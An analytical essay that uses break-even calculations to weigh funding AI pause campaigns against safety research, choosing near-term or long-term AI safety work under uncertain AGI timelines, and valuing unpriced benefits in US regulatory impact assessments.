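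The student also compares AI safety with GiveWell's charities, and values a new researcher's work at $5.1 million a year in donations to them. This figure uses a catastrophe probability of 0.75%, attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Because the result rises roughly in proportion to the probability, correcting the error would make it about 33 times as high.

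The level of risk can matter even when the alternative is safety research. Like the modest safety programme, research may remove a smaller share of a high risk than of a low one, which favours the campaign when the risk is high. The loss from delayed benefits also stays the same when the risk is lower. If that loss is worth 1 point, the sign threshold for b is 57% at a 20% risk and 36% at an 8% risk. At a 4% risk, even a good pause only breaks even.

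### Estimates of what a campaign can buy

Miotti and his co-authors estimate that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of winning an international ban with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. The smaller budget would include $16 million for advertising and funding for about 18 people to brief members of Congress. The next table converts these figures into percentage points per $10 million, assuming no chance of a ban without the money.

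| Spending | Campaign lasts one year | Campaign lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| First $50 million a year | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Next $450 million a year | 0.44 | 0.15 |

ControlAI's estimates cover only bans that work. If the campaign also produced three bad pauses for every seven good ones, it would break even with research if each $10 million raised the chance of a working ban by 0.24 points. The first $50 million a year meets that threshold in both columns. The next $450 million falls short if the campaign takes three years. If a ban had a 5% chance of happening anyway, the figures in the first row would halve.

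The percentages are mostly gut feeling, as ControlAI acknowledges. In the comments on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, an online version of the plan, one author explains that two of them guessed independently and got similar answers. One reader asked why the 30% shouldn't be 3% or 0.3%. At 3%, $500 million spent in a single year would buy an average of 0.06 percentage points per $10 million, well below the break-even point.

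ControlAI lists six conditions for success. Two of them are that the issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries, and that the ban includes China or is strong enough to deter it. If each condition had a 68% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of success would be 10%; at 50% each, it would be 1.6%. The author who tried multiplying such probabilities gave up because adding more conditions can lower the result indefinitely. That worry is fair, but it doesn't make the gut estimate more reliable.

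In *Writing Your Representatives*, Dickens makes a narrower estimate, starting from two randomised experiments in which volunteers contacted state legislators about a bill. In New Hampshire, about three messages per legislator raised support by 20 percentage points, and in Michigan, 22 phone calls raised it by 12. Dickens assumes smaller effects, uses voting records to estimate how often such a shift would change the result, and scales up to Congress by population. He then doubles the number of messages needed, because members of Congress probably hear from more people.

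Dickens's median estimate is that changing one vote in Congress takes 2.2 million messages and costs $58 million, mostly in volunteers' time, with a 90% range of $4 million to $500 million. He also gives a figure of $17 million, based on the average number of votes changed per dollar, which is the right figure for calculating expected value. For instance, if changing a vote were equally likely to cost $10 million or $100 million, a donor would on average get one changed vote per $18 million.

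Getting a pause takes much more than changing a vote. At $17 million a vote, messaging beats research in the example if a changed vote has at least a 0.6% chance of leading to a pause. The chance must be at least 2% at $58 million a vote and 17% at $500 million. The estimate is also of little use for a bill that starts far short of a majority, because a small shift would not change the result. Dickens has in mind a federal version of state AI safety laws. He would rather spend $30 million on passing one than on additional alignment research, but he hasn't estimated what that research would achieve.

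### What protests and lobbying achieve

The best evidence on the effects of protest comes from studies that compare places where it unexpectedly rained on the day of a protest, which keeps people at home, with places where it stayed dry. Dickens reviewed five such studies in *Do Protests Work?* He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and hoped to find that protests work. Pooling results from the Tea Party protests, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day, he found that protests raised vote share or public support by about 1.6 percentage points. If an equal number of studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, the figure would be 0.8. Violent protests in the 1960s lowered support for their side among white voters by 5.6 points.

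Dickens left out a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests because rainfall a month before they began predicted the election result almost as well as rainfall during them. He is 90% confident that protests work in some settings. But he reviewed large, nationwide American protests with fairly mainstream demands, so the results may not apply to a few dozen people calling for a ban on superintelligence.

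Disruptive protest may help more moderate groups. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a study in which support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% after a wave of protests by the more radical group Just Stop Oil. A before-and-after poll can't rule out other causes, and the fund has a stake in the finding because it pays for climate activism.

The evidence above concerns public opinion, and the evidence that protests change policy is weaker. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Protest Movements* concludes that most movements achieve little, but a few achieve enough to justify funding a portfolio of them. A donor who funds such a portfolio should expect most grants to fail.

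Evidence on lobbying is mixed. Dickens cites four field experiments in which lobbyists had no significant effect on state legislators' positions, but only three lobbyists took part, and they met each legislator just once or twice. ControlAI has had more visible results in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that about three staff, starting without contacts, won the support of 125 parliamentarians in 16 months. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that each new supporter took less effort than the last, which suggests that early donations may help later ones achieve more.

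The comparison measures signatures and comes from members of a group that works with ControlAI. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI and doesn't mention a ban. By May 2026 the campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment on emergency shutdown powers, but no new law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, one of the campaigns in the comparison, took three and a half years from its launch to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

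### How a campaign could backfire

A campaign can do harm even if no pause follows. One commenter on ControlAI's plan argues that warnings about AI led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments might react similarly by racing to build a powerful weapon. ControlAI's side replies that the founders did what entrepreneurs and researchers normally do, while democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which favours caution. Another commenter thinks the danger is limited because many powerful people already know about AI.

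The 71% threshold covers only the effects of a pause, so it doesn't include this kind of harm. Suppose a government race would add 2.9 points of risk, as much as the average pause removes. The campaign then helps only if it raises the probability of a pause by more than it raises the probability of a race.

Dickens agrees that much past advocacy backfired, because telling people that AI was important encouraged them to build it. He thinks campaigners can avoid this by stressing the danger instead. He argues that if protests don't put people off, milder forms of advocacy probably won't either, though he has no direct evidence for this. Some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he says he doesn't understand why they think so. His brief look at history suggests that weak regulation more often than not leads to stronger regulation rather than reducing support for it, though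 there are examples of both.

A model from Rethink Priorities (2023) includes the chance that a project does harm. Its default settings give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If the project does have an effect, there is a 30% chance that it is harmful, and the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been. With harm of that size, the sign threshold is 1/1.3, or about 77%. The 30% chance of harm is well below this, so the project does more good than harm on average. The default settings are placeholders that users can change, and are not based on evidence about pause campaigns.

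One defender of ControlAI's plan rejects this kind of calculation. He thinks everyone will die without a global ban and that a ban requires mass awareness, so he sees no need to estimate the chance of each good or bad side effect. This argument depends on being almost certain of catastrophe. If the risk without a ban is 99%, a bad pause can add at most 1 percentage point. If a good pause still removes 5 points, making a pause more likely is worthwhile unless the chance of a bad one is above 83%. If the risk is 20%, a campaign that backfires could add much more to it.

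## The arrival date at which near-term work overtakes long-term work

People who work on AI safety have to decide how soon their work needs to produce results. Suppose a research organisation can follow one of two plans. Under the near-term plan, its staff improve safeguards for existing AI systems and produce 1 unit of useful work a year until advanced AI arrives. Under the long-term plan, they train new researchers, which produces nothing for the first L years and then k units a year.

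If AI arrives after T years, the near-term plan has produced T units and the long-term plan has produced k(T − L). The two are equal when

T = kL / (k − 1)

If L is 4 and k is 3, the crossing date is 6 years away. By then both plans have produced 6 units, the near-term plan at 1 unit a year for six years and the long-term plan at 3 units a year for two. The near-term plan is better if AI arrives sooner, and the long-term plan if it arrives later. The table gives the crossing date, in years from now, for other values.

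| Years before the long-term plan produces anything | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

A team that has spent three of the four years on training has one year left, so its crossing date is a year and a half away. That team can be right to finish the plan even when a new team should not start it.

### Why the median is not enough

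It is tempting to compare the crossing date with a median forecast. Suppose AI will arrive in either 3 years or 15.

| | AI in 3 years | AI in 15 years | Average at a 60% chance of 3 years | Average at 80% | Average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term plan | 3 | 15 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Long-term plan | 0 | 33 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

If AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 3 years, the median arrival date is 3 years away, well before the crossing date, but the long-term plan still produces far more on average. It produces 3 fewer units than the near-term plan if AI comes early and 18 more if AI comes late, so the near-term plan is better only when the chance of an early arrival is above 18/21, or about 86%.

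The average arrival date can mislead too. With an 80% chance of arrival in 3 years, the average is 5.4 years, which is also before the crossing date, but the long-term plan is still better. That plan's output can't fall below zero, so arrival in 3 years is no worse for it than arrival in 4, while each year after the fourth adds 3 units. The organisation has to work out what each plan would produce at every possible date, then average the results.

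The gap can be large. Suppose that, until AI arrives, it has the same chance of arriving each year. The long-term plan is then better if that chance is below about 24%, which corresponds to a median arrival time of only two and a half years. At 24%, there is a one-in-three chance that AI hasn't arrived after four years. The organisation would then face the same forecast as it does now, but with three times the output, which exactly offsets the two-in-three chance of producing nothing.

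Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nearly everyone should plan around a wide spread of dates. One of his examples comes from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028 and his median was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates beyond 2050. Ord calculates that this forecast implies a 28% chance of arrival before January 2029, 35% in the next presidential term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

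The median arrival date in that forecast was about four years away, two years before the crossing date. But if we spread arrivals evenly within each term and count all later ones as January 2037, the long-term plan produces 7.9 units on average and the near-term plan 5.8. Using the real later dates would favour the long-term plan even more.

Some projects pay off all at once. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI able to take over the world if its goals were wrong) within five years at about 20%. The book therefore keeps 80% of its value, and is worth writing if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as valuable as the best immediate project. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a project that pays off in January 2033 keeps 37% of its value, so it has to be 2.7 times as valuable. Ord guesses that when a person's best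 option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

Minimising the worst possible regret gives a different answer again. In the two-date example, the organisation can lose at most 3 units by choosing the long-term plan and at most 18 by choosing the near-term plan, so someone following this rule would always choose the long-term plan. That is a mistake when the chance of early arrival is 90%. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview by Rob Wiblin, lists this rule among common errors.

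### When early arrival deserves extra weight

The 86% figure depends on a unit of work being equally valuable whenever AI arrives. But if AI is coming in 3 years, few people are working on the problem and little has been done, so each unit may matter more. If each unit is then worth four times as much, the near-term plan gains 12 instead of 3, and the switching point falls to 18/30, or 60%.

| Change to the example | Chance of arrival in 3 years above which the near-term plan is better |
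|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Near-term work goes out of date after five years | 90% |
| Others would have trained as many researchers by year 10 | 73% |
| Work counts four times as much if AI arrives in 3 years | 60% |
| Four times as much work is only twice as valuable | 52% |

In the case shown in the last row, dividing the staff is attractive. At a 50% chance of early arrival, an even split is worth 3.06 on that scale, compared with 2.87 for putting everyone on the long-term plan and 2.80 for the near-term one. A single researcher often can't split their time this way, but a funder or a large organisation can.

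Researchers disagree about how much extra weight an early arrival deserves. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers what a given effort would achieve if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual argument for favouring 2027 is that the problem would be more neglected and the risk of an AI takeover higher. Forethought accepts both points but thinks they leave out a lot, such as the growth in resources and understanding that more time allows. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by between two and six.

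Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it protects is likely to be good. The note's two authors each estimated this by multiplying four probabilities, including the chance that no tiny group seizes nearly all the world's resources. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. On those figures, someone should aim at 2027 only if they could remove at least 29% more takeover risk in that case than in the 2035 one. The other author got 0.044 and 0.068, which puts the bar at 54%. Both have lower values for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then. (The note prints 0.14 for the first author's 2045 value, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16.)

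Using these ratios also requires a forecast of when automation will arrive. Suppose a researcher can prepare for automation in 2027 or in 2035, but not both. Preparing for 2027 would cut takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points if automation comes that year, and preparing for 2035 would cut it by 1 point if automation comes then. With the first author's values, preparing for 2027 is better if the probability of automation in 2027 is above 46%. With the second author's values, that threshold is 51%.

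Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably do the most good if AI arrives in two to ten years. In its view, skilled people who can start immediately should focus on the early end of that range and funders on the late end, because large sums are hard to spend well in a hurry and funders may later be able to pay for AI researchers instead of human ones. Other work to improve the future, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away. These estimates are fragile. Forethought writes that on a different day, or with a slightly different model, it could easily have rated futures with early AI as the most valuable.

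One commenter on *Broad Timelines* disagrees, and thinks most people should focus on early arrival. This commenter puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They argue that it's easier to plan well for a world that still resembles today's, and that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early. The two-date example already assumes that near-term work remains fully useful, since it counts all 15 years of the near-term plan's output if AI arrives in 15 years. Ord doubts the world would stay similar enough. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different core technology and a Chinese lead in chips, any of which could make today's work less useful.

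### Ord's earlier advice

More than a decade earlier, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) had set out the reasons for working sooner and for working later. He calls the main reason to wait nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help, so a researcher who starts early may solve the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway.

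Other kinds of work help more the earlier they are done, such as correcting a movement's course or gaining skills or influence. Recruiting can compound, since some recruits go on to recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of it might yield a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to happen in stages, each depending on the last. In the crossing-date formula, recruiting raises k, while a long chain of stages sets a minimum for L that more money can't reduce.

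Experts surveyed at the time gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while leading researchers gave even odds by 2050. With 25 to 35 years until those dates, Ord guessed that specialist research might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or strategy might be worth ten times as much. He advised spending the next decade mostly on growth and strategy, then moving towards specialist research.

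The decade is over, and forecast arrival dates have moved closer. By the 2014 reasoning, both changes favour direct work now. Ord's 2026 essay doesn't contradict this, but he suspects that people in the field have shifted too far towards near-term work and are neglecting projects that need five years or more.

### Cook's model of a spending schedule

In 2022, Tristan Cook published a model of a funder who can adjust spending each year instead of committing to one plan. The funder divides money between research, gaining influence and saving. Cook compared two timelines for the arrival of AGI, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. He measured success by the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for later arrival. The table gives the results for a problem of medium difficulty.

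| | Short timeline is correct | Medium timeline is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best schedule for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best schedule for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who planned for the medium timeline and then learned that the short one was correct could raise the measure from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. A funder who made the opposite mistake could raise it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. In the opening summary, Cook reverses the pattern, giving 40% for the move to short timelines and 20% for the move to medium ones. The figures used here come from the body of the write-up, where Cook also says that funders who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain.

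Of the two schedules, the short-timeline one is the better choice only if the probability of the short timeline is above 56%. In a second model, which replaces money with a community's capacity for work, premature effort does more harm. The short-timeline schedule scores 0.134 if the short timeline is correct and 0.148 if the medium timeline is correct, compared with 0.113 and 0.217 for the medium-timeline schedule. The threshold therefore rises to 77%.

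Funders can blend the schedules, which makes exact probabilities less important. Cook found little or no gain from correcting a probability by less than 10 percentage points, because a slightly wrong schedule does almost as well as the best one. Cook also believed that the community was spending far less than even the medium timeline justified. If so, a funder should have spent more whichever timeline was right. These conclusions depended on Cook's guesses about difficulty and returns, and the model is now mainly of historical interest because its short timeline had a median of 2027.

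### Is more timeline research needed?

In 2025, the leader of PauseAI US argued on an online forum that people in AI safety spend too much time on timelines. She thought it had been clear for at least two years that the danger was too high and too close, and that a good intervention shouldn't depend on each new forecast. She had seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for quicker ones, which were often worse. In her view, they were treating the median arrival date as a deadline and ignoring both the work they would finish before it and the chance that AI would arrive later.

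The two-date example shows that her point about deadlines is correct, but whether her broader claim holds depends on the options available. If the chance of arrival in 3 years is 60%, research that might move it to 50% or 70% is worth nothing to an organisation whose switching point is 86%. If early work counts four times as much, the switching point is 60%, and the same research adds 1.5 units to an average of 13.2. She put a pause in the first category because the case for one holds whether AI comes sooner or later than expected. But a campaign has to win before AI arrives. Someone who expects AI in two years has reason to lobby existing officials, while someone who expects it in fifteen has time to build a mass movement.

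A critic agreed that people rely too much on median dates but disagreed that everyone already knows enough. Many of the most important decision-makers, including government officials, don't expect extreme AI capabilities within the decade, and the critic said data-based forecasts had already persuaded some of them.

The PauseAI US leader replied that timelines are a poor way to persuade people because they cause panic and lead listeners to quibble over dates instead of facing the danger. She expected officials to be more receptive once the public was worried. The critic answered that specific forecasts can also jolt people out of a vague sense that nothing can be done, and that published models sometimes imply later dates than those discussed at AI companies. Neither offered evidence on how officials respond, so part of the dispute is an empirical question that a survey could help answer.

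### Forecasts in late 2026 and their record

In 2026, several prominent forecasters came to expect AGI sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had earlier put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. In November 2026 he gave a provisional figure of 65% for its arrival before 2028, according to Digg. His fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

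Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that, unless development slows, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also calls for AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Ord's essay gives an earlier median forecast by Christiano's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person. By November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expected superintelligence, a higher bar, by 2030. In July, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

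Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. According to Live Science, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof, in September 2026.

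Forecasts over a single year did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. For a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60%, against a result of 72.6%. The clear miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, which forecasters underestimated by 20 points.

Todd's results don't justify shortening every timeline in proportion. He blames his early errors partly on doubt about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and says he had corrected this by the end of 2025. A forecast that already assumes the faster trend doesn't need this correction. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Those effects may be a better guide than test scores to when AI will make a long-term plan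 useless.

If the organisation halved all its estimates of the time to arrival, the choice would change more than the probabilities suggest. With arrival in either 1.5 or 7.5 years, the switching point would fall from 86% to 67%, or from 60% to 33% if early work counts four times as much.

### Whether anyone's best plan changed

Legg's estimate rose from 50% to 65%, which passes the 60% switching point only if minimal AGI is the event that ends the usefulness of long-term work. Legg expects full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI. On that estimate, if minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would arrive between late 2030 and late 2033. That range includes the end of 2032, the crossing date for an organisation that starts training researchers now, so either plan could turn out better.

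Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo now sees a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert. His March forecast implied only 28% by about the same date, though for a slightly different definition. For an organisation choosing in December 2026, the near-term plan becomes better when the chance of arrival before 2029 passes about 69%, or about 35% if work before then counts four times as much. These thresholds assume that the rest of his probability is spread across later dates in the same proportions as before. Kokotajlo's change since March would have reversed the choice with the extra weight, but without it the long-term plan would still be better unless "more than 50%" means about 70% or more.

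Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the other side of that debate. He puts the chance of the same event at around 20%, below both switching points. His median for full automation is 2040, and his earlier median for the automation of all remote work was 2045, so his forecast may also have moved, but not enough to change the choice. He and Kokotajlo still agree that the world needs a serious plan for superintelligence and that the United States should stop antagonising China if that plan requires a treaty.

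*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the large funder Coefficient Giving, lists shorter timelines among its reasons for making AI grants faster, and the writer's own timelines have shortened too. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff say they have shifted towards developing strategy and recruiting people to fill gaps that applicants were not filling, and closed an open call for proposals to free up the time. Neither post gives a probability or date at which the old approach stopped being best. The shift is also not clearly one from long-term to near-term work, since finding someone to start a new organisation can take longer than funding one that has already applied.

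Other changes have more to do with money than with timelines. EA Funds is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund because, it says, a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive and the field has too few organisations to use it. Coefficient Giving gave GiveWell a billion dollars, which the commentary *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* attributed to both AI wealth and short timelines. Coefficient Giving did say that AI's potential to transform global health affected its decision, but the link to its own AI wealth is the commentary's inference.

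Ord changed his mind in the opposite direction. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought AI was too close for him to write another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

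## Break-even analysis in government assessments of regulation

A US agency that proposes a major rule normally has to publish a regulatory impact assessment, which sets out the rule's expected costs and benefits. The costs tend to be easier to price than the benefits, because a smokestack filter has a market price and a healthy river or a lower chance of a financial crisis does not.

When a rule's main benefit has no price, the agency subtracts the benefits it can price from the total costs. It then restates the difference in terms officials can picture, such as how many lives the rule would need to save, how many attacks it would need to prevent, or how much it would need to cut the yearly probability of a disaster. Finally, the agency judges whether the rule is likely to achieve that much.

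*Circular No. A-4* (2023), guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, gives the example of a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and saves lives worth $190 million. The pollution also makes 100,000 people ill for an average of two days a year, but the agency doesn't know what share of those 200,000 sick days the rule would prevent or what avoiding one is worth. The rule covers the remaining $10 million and breaks even if that share multiplied by the value of an avoided sick day is $50.

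| Share of sick days prevented | Value of a day at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 |
| 10% | $500 |
| 25% | $200 |
| 50% | $100 |

Officials who can't settle either number may still be able to rule out some combinations. If they are confident that avoiding a sick day is worth at least $200, the rule needs to prevent at most a quarter of sick days to break even.

Some benefits can't be quantified. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a rule that costs $105 million a year and reduces pollution in rivers and streams. Few people can judge whether cleaner rivers are worth that much. Spread over about 130 million American households, though, the cost is 80 cents each per year, which seems easy to justify. If only the million households nearest the rivers benefit, the cost is $105 for each of them, and the rule is much harder to justify.

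### Which version of Circular A-4 is in force

The current version of the circular dates from September 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023 with a new version that applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* required OMB's director to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one, and OMB did so in a memorandum of February 12. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no later change to the circular up to late June 2026.

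Both versions discuss break-even analysis, which they also call threshold analysis, but the older text recommends it slightly more firmly. It says agencies "should also consider" such an analysis when they can't put a monetary value on important effects, while the 2023 text says they "may". The 2023 text explains more about how to do it. It suggests calculating how much a rule would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe, and finding the point at which a different version of the rule would become the best choice, as well as the point at which the net benefit would reach zero. It also warns agencies against implying that they are certain of the answer. An agency can still follow this advice, but OMB no longer issues it as guidance.

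British officials calculate switching values for inputs they have already estimated, so they can tell how far an estimate could be off before the decision would change. An American agency with an unpriced benefit can calculate how much the benefit must be worth for the regulation to break even, but it has no estimate to compare with that value, so it can't tell how much room for error there is.

### Cameras, food and terrorist attacks

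In 2014, the US Department of Transportation decided to require rear-visibility cameras in all new vehicles sold after 2018. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, reports that the department expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, and perhaps as much as $924 million. It estimated the benefits it could price at $265 million to $396 million, or $595 million at most. At the midpoints of the main ranges, the costs exceed these benefits by about $250 million.

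The department listed several benefits that it had not priced. Many of the people at risk are very young children, so the usual value of about $9 million per death prevented might be too low. Some drivers accidentally kill their own children and suffer for the rest of their lives. Disabled and old people are also at risk and have unusual difficulty protecting themselves. Cameras also make parking easier.

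If the figures cover a year's sales of about 16 million vehicles, the gap is roughly $16 per vehicle. Easier parking alone is plausibly worth that much to the average buyer, and the prices people had paid for optional cameras could help check this. Market prices can't be used to check the value of sparing a parent anguish, but one can still calculate how much extra weight it would need. If all the priced benefits came from preventing deaths, valuing each prevented death at about $16 million instead of $9 million would close the gap.

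The least favourable figures, a cost of $924 million and benefits of $265 million, would raise the gap to $659 million, or $41 per vehicle. With the highest estimate of the benefits and the lowest cost in the main range, the priced benefits alone cover the cost. Uncertainty about the effects the department priced therefore matters as much here as the effects it left out.

The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a March 2026 defence of break-even analysis, describes a 2015 Food and Drug Administration rule on food safety. The rule required food facilities to introduce controls against the hazards they identified and to record where food came from and where it went. The agency could estimate what this would cost but not how many illnesses it would prevent, because outbreaks are sporadic and supply chains are complicated. It therefore calculated how effective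 the rule would need to be for its benefits to equal its costs.

If compliance cost $400 million a year and illnesses from the foods the rule covers cost $2 billion, the rule would have to prevent a fifth of those illnesses to break even. Specialists can compare that fraction with what similar controls have achieved elsewhere, and after a few years the agency can check whether illness has fallen. The rule was also meant to deter deliberate contamination, which is so rare that neither check works well for it.

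Rules against terrorism target rare events, and their break-even results depend heavily on which attack the agency assumes. A security rule that costs $100 million a year would have to prevent one attack every five years to break even if each did $500 million of damage, the figure Mueller and Stewart use for an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing. If each attack did $50 billion of damage, the rule would have to prevent only one every 500 years. Attacks that large are also far less common, so the second requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. An agency that reports only the larger scenario can make a weak rule look worthwhile, so it should report several scenarios and say how often it expects each attack without the rule.

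### Sunstein's case for the method

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations between 2009 and 2012. He argues that agencies should put a monetary value on every effect they can, admit which effects they can't value, and use break-even analysis to decide what to do about those. Officials have to choose anyway, and he thinks they choose better when they have to think about a rule's consequences than when anecdotes, dogma or interest-group pressure guide them.

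Sunstein thinks the method works best when the agency can put a lower or upper bound on the missing benefit. The river rule costs $105 million. If its benefits are certainly worth at least $120 million, officials should adopt it, even if the true value might be ten times higher. If the benefits can't be worth more than $80 million, they should reject it. If the bounds are $60 million and $200 million, they don't determine the decision, because the break-even value is between them.

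When there are no direct bounds, an agency can look for a comparable benefit that already has a value. The most common comparison is with the value of a statistical life. If people will each pay $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, 100,000 people will together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Sunstein suggests that this figure can serve as an upper bound for many nonfatal harms.

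If that fails too, Sunstein recommends "conditional justification," in which the agency states which facts are missing and what they would have to be for the benefits to justify the costs. Critics can then see exactly which claim to dispute, but this doesn't settle whether officials should adopt the rule. He accepts that in rare cases even this won't produce a decision, and regulators will simply have to pick.

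He also separates missing knowledge from two other reasons for declining to quantify a benefit. One is that the number would measure the wrong thing. Suppose people in wheelchairs would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. That amount may understate how much access improves their lives, and disability law was never meant to limit access to those willing to pay for it. The other is that dignity and money are different kinds of good, so converting one into the other may distort both.

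Sunstein takes these objections seriously but replies that officials who decide whether to require access cannot avoid assigning it some value. He suggests that the $200 might be a lower bound. On that view, access that costs $150 a year per user is clearly worth providing. If it costs $300, officials still have to argue about what dignity is worth.

Some people would rather leave such arguments to politicians from the start. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) accepts that the president and the president's appointees make the final decision, and asks whether analysts can help them make it. A break-even figure can help modestly. An analyst can tell an elected official that cleaner rivers must be worth at least 80 cents a household for the rule to break even, and the official can then decide whether they are.

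### Farber's objections

In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, replies to Sunstein. He agrees that bounding a risk is easier than estimating it, since someone who can't defend a figure of 15% may be able to defend a range of 10% to 20%. But agencies turn to break-even analysis when they know too little to make an estimate, and he doubts that they will then know enough to set reliable bounds.

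Farber's main worry is that agencies will set the upper bound too low. Officials failed to plan for hijackers using passenger jets as weapons, a blowout on a deep-water oil rig, or a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Farber attributes these failures partly to groupthink and optimism, and partly to experience, because an agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident comes to treat the risk as zero. The White House reviewers who check the agency's work may make the same mistakes, especially since much of their job is to restrain regulators they consider overzealous.

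Even with the right range, an agency can go wrong by asking whether the benefits will *probably* exceed the break-even value. Suppose a $100 million rule has a 90% chance of averting $40 million of harm and a 10% chance of averting $2 billion. The benefits will most likely fall short of the cost, but they average $236 million, so the rule is worth adopting. An agency that dismissed the $2 billion case as far-fetched would wrongly reject it.

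This criticism applies to a careless version of the method. Sunstein allows for bounds on expected value, and an agency that uses them avoids the mistake if it has thought of the bad case and given it a sensible probability. Farber's doubts about whether agencies can do that apply with or without a break-even calculation.

Comparisons with other values can also mislead. In its analysis of rules against rape in prison, the US government valued preventing the rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. Farber points out that this implies a person would accept an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of being raped each year for a pay rise of about $4,000, which he sees no particular reason to believe.

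The break-even number depends heavily on the choice of comparison. If a prison rule cost $45 million a year, it would have to prevent 145 rapes at the lower value and 94 at the higher one. With the $9 million value of a statistical life as an upper bound, it would have to prevent five. That bound is useful only for rejecting a rule that would prevent fewer than five. For any number between five and 145, officials would have to decide how bad rape is compared with death, the judgment they had hoped to avoid.

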